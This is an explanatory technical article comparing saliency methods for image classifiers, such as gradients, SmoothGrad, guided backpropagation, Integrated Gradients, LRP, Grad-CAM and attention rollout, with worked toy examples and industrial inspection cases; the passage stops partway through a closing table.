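# Choosing a saliency method for an image classifier, and whether a convincing heatmap is a good reason to choose it

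## What a saliency map is and why it is hard to check

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image. It scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "sound" and "defective". Most image classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network put a picture in a given class. A saliency map is one attempt to explain why. There are many methods for computing these maps, and two methods often give different maps for the same classifier and image.

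*Evaluation of Explainable AI methods for Classification Tasks in Visual Inspection* (Forcher, Menold and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from Bosch's production of fuel-injection equipment. Software cuts the coated ring of a cylindrical part out of a photograph, unrolls it and stacks it in strips. A classifier then labels the result as good or as one of four kinds of coating failure. The team used three methods to compute heatmaps for one faulty ring with three problem areas. The plain gradient and a variant of it, guided backpropagation, highlighted the three areas, but the deconvolutional network, an older related method, did not. The team dropped it and kept the other two.

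Anyone looking at the pictures would probably do the same. But the team also moved each image a tiny step in the direction a heatmap indicated, measured how far the classifier's probability for the fault fell, and divided that by the fall along the exact gradient. The gradient scores 1.000 by construction. The deconvolutional network scored -0.050, and guided backpropagation, whose map looked right, scored 0.000. This measure is hardly neutral, since it treats the gradient as correct and penalises any method that measures something else. Forcher and colleagues concede that comparing a wider range of methods would need a clearer definition of "correct".

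### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional classifier slides small windows of learned weights, called filters, across that grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values under the window and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a short vertical edge. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

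In between, a ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling shrinks the feature maps, which saves computation but loses precision about where a pattern occurred. In an example from Stanford University course notes, twelve filters turn a small image into twelve feature maps of 32 by 32 values, and pooling cuts these to 16 by 16. A last layer combines everything into one number per class, the class score. The softmax formula then converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "scratch" can therefore rise just because the score for "damage" fell, so it matters whether a heatmap explains the score or the probability.

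Let $S_c(x)$ be the score of class $c$ on an image $x$ with pixels $x_1, x_2, \dots$. The gradient is the list of numbers $\partial S_c/\partial x_j$, one per pixel. Each number is the rate at which the score changes when pixel $j$ changes by a tiny amount and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

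A pixel can have a large gradient and still add nothing to the class score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$. The gradient for pixel $j$ is its weight $w_j$, whatever the pixel's value, while the pixel adds $w_jx_j$ to the score. A black pixel with value 0 and weight 3 therefore has a gradient of 3 and a contribution of 0. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, use the weighted sum to argue that the gradients and the contributions are both legitimate explanations with different goals.

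*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a heatmap misses an input that matters. The network has one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient heatmap would leave the input dark, even though the whole output of 1 is due to $x$ not being 0.

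There are at least two ways to measure how much a pixel mattered. One is to estimate how much a small change to the pixel would affect the classifier's output, and another is to estimate the effect of removing the pixel. When two heatmaps disagree, both may therefore have been calculated correctly.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

People also mean different things by a *good* heatmap. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about programs that process language, but researchers who work on images have adopted the distinction. A heatmap is plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects to see, and faithful to the extent that it matches what the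 classifier used.

A map can be faithful without being plausible. Wang and Wang built an example from a classifier of handwritten digits that computes nothing but weighted sums, so that anyone can work out each pixel's contribution with a multiplication. They checked how often the pixel with the largest contribution fell inside a box around the digit, and it always did. Then they altered the weights for the pixel in the top left corner so that this pixel contributed more than any other to every class score. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the ranking of the digits did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The share of images whose top pixel lay inside the box fell from 100% to 0%. The new heatmaps look absurd, and they report the arithmetic exactly. (One could object that a pixel which lifts all ten scores equally has no say in which digit wins. That is true, and it means the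 map is faithful to the class score and not to the choice between classes. The map is odd because the classifier is odd.)

An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any picture, can produce a map that is plausible without being faithful. Given a photograph of a scratched plate, it will trace the scratch. The result could pass for a good explanation of a scratch classifier, yet it would be the same for every classifier, including an untrained one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because some popular saliency methods turned out to behave similarly.

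Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the program's actual reasoning. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. A user needs to know whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

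### Why there is no ground truth

Judging whether a heatmap is right requires a correct heatmap to compare it with. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, name the lack of one as the reason comparing methods remains a long-standing challenge, and Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, still start from the same difficulty. More labels would not help, because an expert can outline a visible scratch but cannot see what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them.

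In industrial inspection, defect outlines are sometimes available and are easily mistaken for an answer key for heatmaps. In *Explaining Defect Detection with Saliency Maps*, Lorentz, Aouada and colleagues trained a classifier on images of steel sheets and scored several saliency methods by how much of each heatmap fell inside or close to defect areas that people had marked. They call these areas the ground truth, but the areas only show where the steel is defective. For a second classifier trained on different data, the correct heatmap may well be different, even though the outlines are the same. For example, if most scratched sheets in the training set came from a production line whose camera left a dark band at the edge of the frame, the classifier might learn to rely on the band. A faithful heatmap would then be bright along the edge, and it would score badly.

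A heatmap can differ from the object's outline even when the classifier is working sensibly. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlights the leaf underneath. These butterflies sit on leaves, so the leaf may have contributed to the classifier's score. A test that counts only the heat inside a box around the butterfly would treat the highlighted leaf as an error.

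One way to check a heatmap without relying on people's marks is to alter the pixels it ranks highest and measure how the classifier's score changes. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered images can be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Another way is to create tasks where the relevant inputs are already known. Schwenke and Atzmueller did this with datasets built from logical rules, which determine the inputs a correct classification needs. Every saliency method they analysed missed some of the needed information in some scenario. This is a useful warning, though classifying data built from logical rules is very different from inspecting steel.

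### Testing the classifier and testing the method

People use heatmaps to check either a classifier or the saliency method itself, and the two uses are easy to mix up. An engineer checking a classifier assumes the saliency method is sound, while a researcher checking the method needs a classifier whose workings are already understood.

In a well-known study, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that did very well on a standard photo collection. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides the classifier's output among the pixels. On some horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner, away from the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and nobody had noticed it. The tag was a shortcut, a cue that predicts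 the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object being classified.

The heatmap looked wrong, but later experiments established that it was right. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, which markedly weakened the classifier's decision but hardly changed that of a deep network trained for the same task. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

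A map that looks mostly right can lead to a similar discovery. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a detector that flags a product photograph when it differs too much from photographs of flawless items. The heatmaps lay largely on the real defects, but some heat fell on the background. The team traced this background heat to very fine image detail, then switched to a resizing routine that smooths such detail away. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images had, if anything, improved.

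Testing a saliency method requires a classifier whose basis for its decisions is already known, like Wang and Wang's digit classifier. The steel study had no such classifier. Lorentz and colleagues ranked methods by how much their heatmaps overlapped with the defects, which makes sense only if the classifier relied on the defects. They assumed it did because it was 89% accurate and they used only images that it labelled with high confidence. But the horse classifier was accurate too, so accuracy doesn't establish what a classifier relies on.

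When neither the classifier nor the method is beyond doubt, which is the normal situation in a factory, an odd heatmap is very hard to read. *Neural Network Attributions (2019)* puts it flatly: nobody can tell whether such a map is an artefact of the method or the result of something bad that the network learned. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, extend the point to maps that look fine, because a flawed method applied to a flawed classifier can produce a convincing picture by accident. The possibilities for a defective part are these:

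| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier relied on the defect** | Heat on the defect | Heat anywhere, perhaps on the defect |
| **Classifier relied on something else** | Heat away from the defect | Heat anywhere, perhaps on the defect |

Heat on the defect rules out only the bottom left cell, and heat elsewhere rules out only the top left one. Either way, three explanations remain possible, and choosing among them requires evidence from outside the map, such as the evidence from the pasted tag.

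Published work often stops short of that. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models, and found that one in three evaluated it only with hand-picked examples. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) write in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that most papers in industrial inspection still show only that a heatmap covers "the right region".

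An engineer can choose a saliency method by look, by faithfulness tests, or by usefulness. Choosing by look means preferring the method whose heatmaps best match what a knowledgeable person expects. At Bosch, this left both the gradient and guided backpropagation as candidates. Faithfulness tests compare a heatmap with the classifier's measured behaviour, without using human opinion of the picture. Choosing by usefulness means keeping whichever method most helps inspectors or engineers do their own task, such as noticing when the classifier has made a mistake.

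## How gradients, activations and relevance become heatmaps

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the two methods that the Bosch team kept, are computed in almost the same way. They differ in one rule about ReLUs, yet because of that rule guided backpropagation can give the same picture for two competing classes. Such effects are hard to see in a network with millions of weights, so it helps to work through the methods on a network small enough to calculate by hand. This one has three pixels, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

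$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_3)$$

$$S_A=2h_1-h_2, \qquad S_B=h_1-2h_2$$

For the image $x=(2,1,1)$, the hidden units are $h_1=3$ and $h_2=2$. The class scores are $S_A=4$ and $S_B=-1$, so the network chooses A. Unit $h_1$ raises both scores and $h_2$ lowers both. Pixel 1 feeds only $h_1$, pixel 3 feeds only $h_2$, and pixel 2 feeds both.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heatmaps from the gradient of a large image classifier. A deep network is not a weighted sum of its pixels, but close to a given image $x^0$ it behaves almost like one:

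$$S_c(x)\approx S_c(x^0)+\sum_j w_j\,(x_j-x^0_j), \qquad w_j=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}\ \text{at}\ x^0$$

In the small network, pixel 1 affects class A only through $h_1$, which has weight 2, so its gradient is 2. Pixel 2 acts through both $h_1$ and $h_2$, which has weight -1, so its gradient is $2-1=1$. Pixel 3 acts only through $h_2$, so its gradient is -1. The full gradient for A is $(2,1,-1)$, and the same reasoning gives $(1,-1,-2)$ for B. Raising pixel 3 by 0.1 would lower the score for A from 4 to 3.9.

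*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) argues that the gradient does not, strictly speaking, explain the classifier's decision. It indicates which changes would make a photograph more or less car-like to the classifier, not which parts of the photograph counted in favour of "car".

Gradient maps of real photographs also tend to look like scattered dots, only roughly concentrated on the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might be central to the classifier's decision, in which case the map is right. Or the gradient might vary so much with small changes to the image that its value at any single image means little. When they altered an image by an amount too small for a person to see, the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives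 for the pixel they tracked changed a great deal.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy was to average. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The user has to choose the noise level $\sigma$ and the sample count $n$. The noise level is set as a share of the image's range of pixel values. For an image with values from 0 to 255, 10% means a standard deviation of about 25. Smilkov and colleagues preferred the look of maps made with 10% to 20% noise, though they note that the best level varies between images. Too little noise leaves the dots in place, and too much obscures the structure of the image. The random error in the mean shrinks with the square root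 of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. They saw little further change beyond 50 samples.

In the three-pixel network, SmoothGrad at the usual noise levels changes nothing, because both ReLUs stay on in practically every noisy copy and the gradient stays at $(2,1,-1)$. The average differs from the plain gradient only when the noise switches ReLUs on or off. With an unrealistically high $\sigma$ of 2, $h_1$ switches off in about 14% of copies and $h_2$ in about 24%, and the average for A becomes roughly $(1.7, 1.0, -0.8)$.

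Large networks always have some ReLUs close to their switching points. Suppose a background pixel has a gradient of +5 in the original image and the noise flips it between +5 and -5, while a pixel on a scratch has a gradient of +3 in every noisy copy. In the plain map, the background pixel is brighter than the scratch. After averaging, the background pixel is near 0 and the scratch is at +3, so the map looks much cleaner.

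The cleaner map may not be more accurate. The background pixel's gradient was 5 for the image the classifier received. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score over the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad describes a smoothed version of the classifier. An engineer may want to know about that version, since a sensitivity that disappears with a little camera noise has little practical importance. But averaging removes whatever fluctuates across the copies, even if the classifier relied on it for this image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accepts a slight loss of precision about the exact image in exchange for a clearer map.

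The added noise can also do harm, because it pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, for example by brightening a pixel that is already white. The network's gradients for the resulting samples have little to do with real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these samples and puts its proportion at up to 12.62%.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient, but they acknowledged that they had no ground truth. They also found that adding noise during training makes the maps cleaner still. However, this training produces a different classifier, so its maps don't explain the original one.

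### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces clean maps in a single backward pass, by discarding part of the gradient. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it to show which patterns in an image excite a unit high up in a network. The change concerns what happens when the backward signal $g$ reaches a ReLU whose input in the forward pass was $z$:

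| Method | The signal $g$ passes if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $z>0$ |
| Deconvolutional network | $g>0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $z>0$ and $g>0$ |

For class A, the signal is 2 when it reaches $h_1$ and -1 when it reaches $h_2$. Both units were active, so the plain gradient lets both signals through, but guided backpropagation blocks the -1. The remaining 2 at $h_1$ goes to pixels 1 and 2, so the map is $(2,2,0)$. For class B, the signals are 1 and -2, the -2 is blocked, and the map is $(1,1,0)$. Software normally divides a map by its largest value before display, so both maps become $(1,1,0)$ and the pictures for A and B are identical.

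The map for B badly misrepresents the gradient. Pixel 3 has the strongest effect on B's score but is missing from the map. Pixel 2 lowers the score when it gets brighter, but the map gives it a positive value. Springenberg and colleagues state that their method doesn't compute a true gradient. They deliberately dropped the negative signals because those come from units that reduce the activation they wanted to visualise. This makes sense for finding out what excites a unit, but less so for finding out why a classifier preferred one class to another, because evidence against a class is part of the reason.

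Discarding signals also explains much of the sharpness. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant in which a pixel shows up only if an unbroken path of active units and positive derivatives connects it to the output. Many pixels have no such path and are exactly zero, which gives a dark background with little noise. According to one theory, guided backpropagation largely recovers the image itself.

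The problem with classes also occurs in full-sized networks. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show a photograph of a cat and a dog whose guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are very similar. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but was the worst at separating two objects in one picture. It was also prone to fail on images with a uniform background. They tested everyday photographs, but the failures on uniform backgrounds could matter for inspection, where much of the image may be bare metal.

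Samek and colleagues point out that, apart from the choice of output, the older deconvolutional network takes information about the particular image only from the pooling layers, which record where each maximum was. In a network without pooling, the method shows features that are salient on average and doesn't explain the particular image.

### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Cleaning up the gradient still leaves a measure of sensitivity. Gradient times input carries the contribution $w_jx_j$ over from the weighted sum to a deep network, with the gradient in place of the weight:

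$$R_j=x_j\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}$$

For class A this gives $(4,1,-1)$, which adds up to the score of 4. For class B it gives $(2,-1,-2)$, which adds up to -1. So the map accounts for the whole score, and it takes no more computation than the gradient.

The sums come out exactly because the network has no biases, which are constants that a unit adds to its input. Most real networks have them. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 from every pixel value before it enters the network and adds a bias of 2 to each hidden unit to compensate. This changes only the numerical code for brightness, so the classifier gives every photograph the same scores as before. The image is now $(1,0,0)$, the hidden units are still 3 and 2, and the gradient is still $(2,1,-1)$. But gradient times input has changed from $(4,1,-1)$ to $(2,0,0)$, and the biases now account for half the score.

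Shifts like this are routine. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, trained their network on zero-centred images. Gradient times input can never highlight the shade coded as 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if that shade is black, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background. The same would be true of a black scratch.

Gradient times input also inherits the gradient's blind spot for saturated inputs, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes. In the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from the previous section, the gradient at $x=2$ is zero, and two times zero is still zero. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this by collecting gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image:

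$$IG_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+t\,(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

Between $x'=0$ and $x=2$, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole output. In general, the values add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A program approximates the integral with a series of steps along the line, each of which needs a backward pass.

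Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. In the three-pixel network, this gives $(4,1,-1)$ again, since both ReLUs stay on along the line from the baseline to the image. With a uniformly bright baseline of $(2,2,2)$, the map becomes $(0,-1,1)$. Pixel 1 had the largest attribution and now has none, because it has the same value in the image and in the baseline. Both maps are correct, but the first accounts for the difference in output between this image and a black one, and the second for the difference between this image and a bright one, which is zero here.

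### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, the method that revealed the source tag on the horse pictures, also divides the score among the pixels, but without gradients. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) first give the output unit a relevance equal to the score. Each unit then distributes its relevance among the units that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. The central requirement, called conservation, is that the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

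Many ways of distributing relevance satisfy this requirement, and Bach and colleagues say plainly that LRP is a set of constraints, with more than one possible solution. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$, its contribution is $z_{ik}=a_iw_{ik}$, and it receives

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{z_{ik}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k, \qquad z_k=\sum_i z_{ik}$$

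where any bias of unit $k$ also counts towards $z_k$. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, the calculation for class A goes as follows:

1. The output has relevance 4. The unit $h_1$ contributed $2\times3=6$ to it and $h_2$ contributed -2, so $h_1$ receives 6 and $h_2$ receives -2.
2. Two thirds of $h_1$'s input came from pixel 1 and one third from pixel 2, so they receive 4 and 2.
3. Half of $h_2$'s input came from pixel 2 and half from pixel 3, so each receives -1.
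4. The totals are 4 for pixel 1, $2-1=1$ for pixel 2 and -1 for pixel 3.

The result, $(4,1,-1)$, is the same as gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that epsilon-LRP and gradient times input coincide in networks made of piecewise linear parts, such as ReLUs, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, if the calculation includes the biases. So when an engineer runs both methods on such a network with a tiny $\varepsilon$, their agreement isn't independent evidence that either heatmap is right.

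The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps relevance from becoming very large when the contributions to a unit nearly cancel. If the contributions are 100 and -99.9, they add up to 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ the rule would multiply the unit's relevance by 1,000 for one input and by -999 for the other. A positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero but reduces the total relevance passed on. With $\varepsilon=1$, the map for class A shrinks to about $(2.40, 0.67, -0.53)$, which adds up to 2.53. Biases also absorb relevance. In the version of the network with shifted pixel values, the epsilon rule gives $(2,0,0)$, again like gradient times input.

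The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ik}^+}{z_k^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ik}^-}{z_k^-}\right)R_k, \qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

Here $z_k^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions to unit $k$ and $z_k^-$ is the sum of the negative ones. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, only positive contributions count. For class A, $h_1$ receives the whole relevance of 4 and splits it two to one between pixels 1 and 2, which gives $(8/3,4/3,0)$. The values still add up to 4, but pixel 3 gets zero relevance even though it lowered the score.

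This setting can conceal differences between classes. The score for class B is -1, and $h_1$ made the only positive contribution, so $h_1$ receives the whole -1 and the pixels get $(-2/3,-1/3,0)$. Up to sign and scale, this is the map for class A. It is also odd that $h_1$ gets negative relevance, since it raised the score for B. Samek and colleagues used $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=-1$, which keeps negative evidence in the calculation. For class A, that setting would give $h_1$ a relevance of 8 and $h_2$ a relevance of -4.

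LRP depends on a network's internal structure, so two networks that always give the same output can get different maps. A method that always gives such networks the same map has implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists as a property that SmoothGrad has and LRP lacks. For example, if pixels are never negative, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ are always equal, and pixel 2 never affects their value. At $x=(2,1)$ both equal 2, but LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the map $(2,0)$ for the first network and $(4/3,2/3)$ for the second, where pixel 2 receives a third of the relevance. That $2/3$ is an error for someone who wants to know what the output depends on, although one could argue that the internal structure is part of how the classifier reached its answer. The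 epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$ gives $(2,0)$ for both networks.

In practice, people use different rules for different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=1$ to the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs justification. A report that an image was "explained with LRP" is therefore incomplete unless it names the rules and their settings.

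### CAM and Grad-CAM

The methods so far go all the way back to the pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM) stops at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to large patterns but still preserve roughly where in the image each pattern occurred. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised it for networks with a particular ending. Global average pooling reduces each of the last feature maps $f_k$ to its mean, and one linear layer multiplies the means by weights $w_k^c$ and adds them up to get the class score. With $Z$ positions $(u,v)$ in each feature map,

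$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}f_k(u,v)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v), \qquad M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w^c_k f_k(u,v)$$

The heatmap is $M_c$. Swapping the order of two sums in the score gives this map, so in such a network the map breaks the score down exactly by position, apart from any bias in the last layer.

The three-pixel network has no feature maps, so take two of size 2 by 2, with weights 1 and -1:

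$$f_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad f_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad M_c=f_1-f_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The means of the feature maps are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 0.5, which is also the mean of $M_c$. The top left corner raises the class score and the bottom right corner lowers it.

Few networks have the required ending, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt several and trained them further. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, but AlexNet's error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, then fell to 44.9% when they added two convolutional layers. An engineer who rebuilds a working classifier this way gets heatmaps that explain the rebuilt network rather than the original.

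Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for rebuilding. Their method, Grad-CAM, gets the weight of each feature map from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(u,v)}, \qquad L_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c f_k\Big)$$

If the network does end in average pooling and a linear layer, then raising any one position in $f_k$ by a small amount raises the mean by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w_k^c/Z$. The gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so its average is also $w_k^c/Z$. In the example, the weights 1 and -1 become $1/4$ and $-1/4$, and the weighted sum is

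$$\tfrac14 f_1-\tfrac14 f_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the CAM map divided by 4. Rescaling the map for display removes the factor, so the two methods give the same result up to this step.

Then the final ReLU turns the -0.5 into 0, so the map no longer shows the evidence against the class. If the 2 in the second feature map were an 8, the class score would fall from 0.5 to -1 and the network might choose another class, but the Grad-CAM map would not change. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that support the class, because they thought negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. Leaving out the ReLU raised their error at locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, a map does well on that test by covering the object that people have marked. An inspector who wants to know why a part narrowly passed might be most interested in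 the regions that Grad-CAM leaves out.

In networks with a more complicated ending, Grad-CAM is only an approximation, and averaging the gradients can distort the map. Take a single feature map whose positions feed the score directly, each with its own weight:

$$f=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{weights}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left corner adds 12 to the score and the bottom right corner subtracts 4. The average of the four weights is 0.5, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5 and gives both corners a value of 2. Both therefore appear to raise the score equally. The final ReLU doesn't correct this, because the averaging has already removed the minus sign.

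CAM and Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer in these studies had only 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 positions. On an image 224 pixels wide, one of 14 positions covers 16 pixels, several times the width of a fine crack. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps were worse at locating the object. Their Guided Grad-CAM method enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map. The product is sharp and changes with the class, but its fine detail comes from the guided backpropagation map, so the striped fur it picks out on a cat is no better supported than it was in that map.

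### Attention rollout for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the network uses that token to classify the image. Each pair of patches already has an attention weight, so the weights of the last layer are easy to display as a heatmap.

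By the last layer, however, the tokens have already mixed. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) proposes attention rollout, which follows the mixing through all the layers. For layer $\ell$, it takes the matrix of attention weights $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, typically an average over several sets that the layer computes in parallel, and combines it with the identity matrix $I$. The identity represents the residual connection, through which each token also carries its own content forward. Multiplying the layers together gives the rollout:

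$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I, \qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The row of $R$ for the class token, reshaped into a grid, is the heatmap. For example, in a transformer with two layers and two patches, the class token might give patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2 in the last layer. If both patches attended only to patch 2 in the first layer, and the class token attended to both equally, the rollout gives 0.325 to patch 1, 0.425 to patch 2 and 0.25 to the class token itself. Patch 2 now ranks above patch 1 because much of what the class token took from patch 1 originally came from patch 2.

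Rollout has no term for the class, so it gives the same map for "scratch" as for "sound". Jia and colleagues, who use it on industrial images, note that it estimates what reaches the class token regardless of which class score is highest. Rollout also leaves out much of the computation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that it ignores the nonlinear steps between attention layers, and that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the map as a description of how attention spreads information, without claiming that it tracks the network's internal states exactly.

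LRP needs additional rules to produce class-specific maps for transformers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) supplies them for attention and residual connections, where the usual rules would not preserve the total relevance.

### Resolution, cost and suitable networks

All these methods require access to the network's internals, whereas masking and surrogate methods such as LIME, SHAP and RISE can work from its outputs alone. The compute requirements below are for one image and one class.

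| Method | What the map estimates | Resolution | Computation | Suitable networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change to each pixel | Pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Any with usable derivatives |
| SmoothGrad | The same effect, averaged over noisy copies | Pixel | About 50 forward and backward passes | Any with usable derivatives |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels excite the class output through positive signals | Pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Networks with ReLUs |
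| Gradient times input | Contribution of each pixel compared with a value of zero | Pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Any with usable derivatives |
| Integrated Gradients | Contribution of each pixel compared with a chosen baseline | Pixel | One forward and one backward pass per step | Any with usable derivatives |
| LRP | Each pixel's share of the score under the chosen rules | Pixel | One forward pass and one relevance pass | Layered networks with a rule for every type of layer |
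| CAM | Contribution of each position in the last feature maps | Often 14 by 14 | One forward pass | Convolutional, ending in average pooling and one linear layer |
| Grad-CAM | Approximate positive contribution of each position | Often 14 by 14 | One forward and a partial backward pass | Convolutional networks generally |
| Attention rollout | How much of each patch reaches the class token through attention | Patch | One forward pass and some matrix products | Plain vision transformers |

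The last column matters more than it may seem. Jia and colleagues, for example, applied rollout to a plain vision transformer but not to Swin-Tiny, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the numbers are meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline and the propagation rule, and they ask researchers to report these choices with the heatmap.

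### From numbers to colours

A list of scores is not yet a picture, and the remaining steps can change a reader's impression as much as a change of method. The gradient for class A, $(2,1,-1)$, can appear in at least four ways:

| Treatment | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values, divide by the largest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
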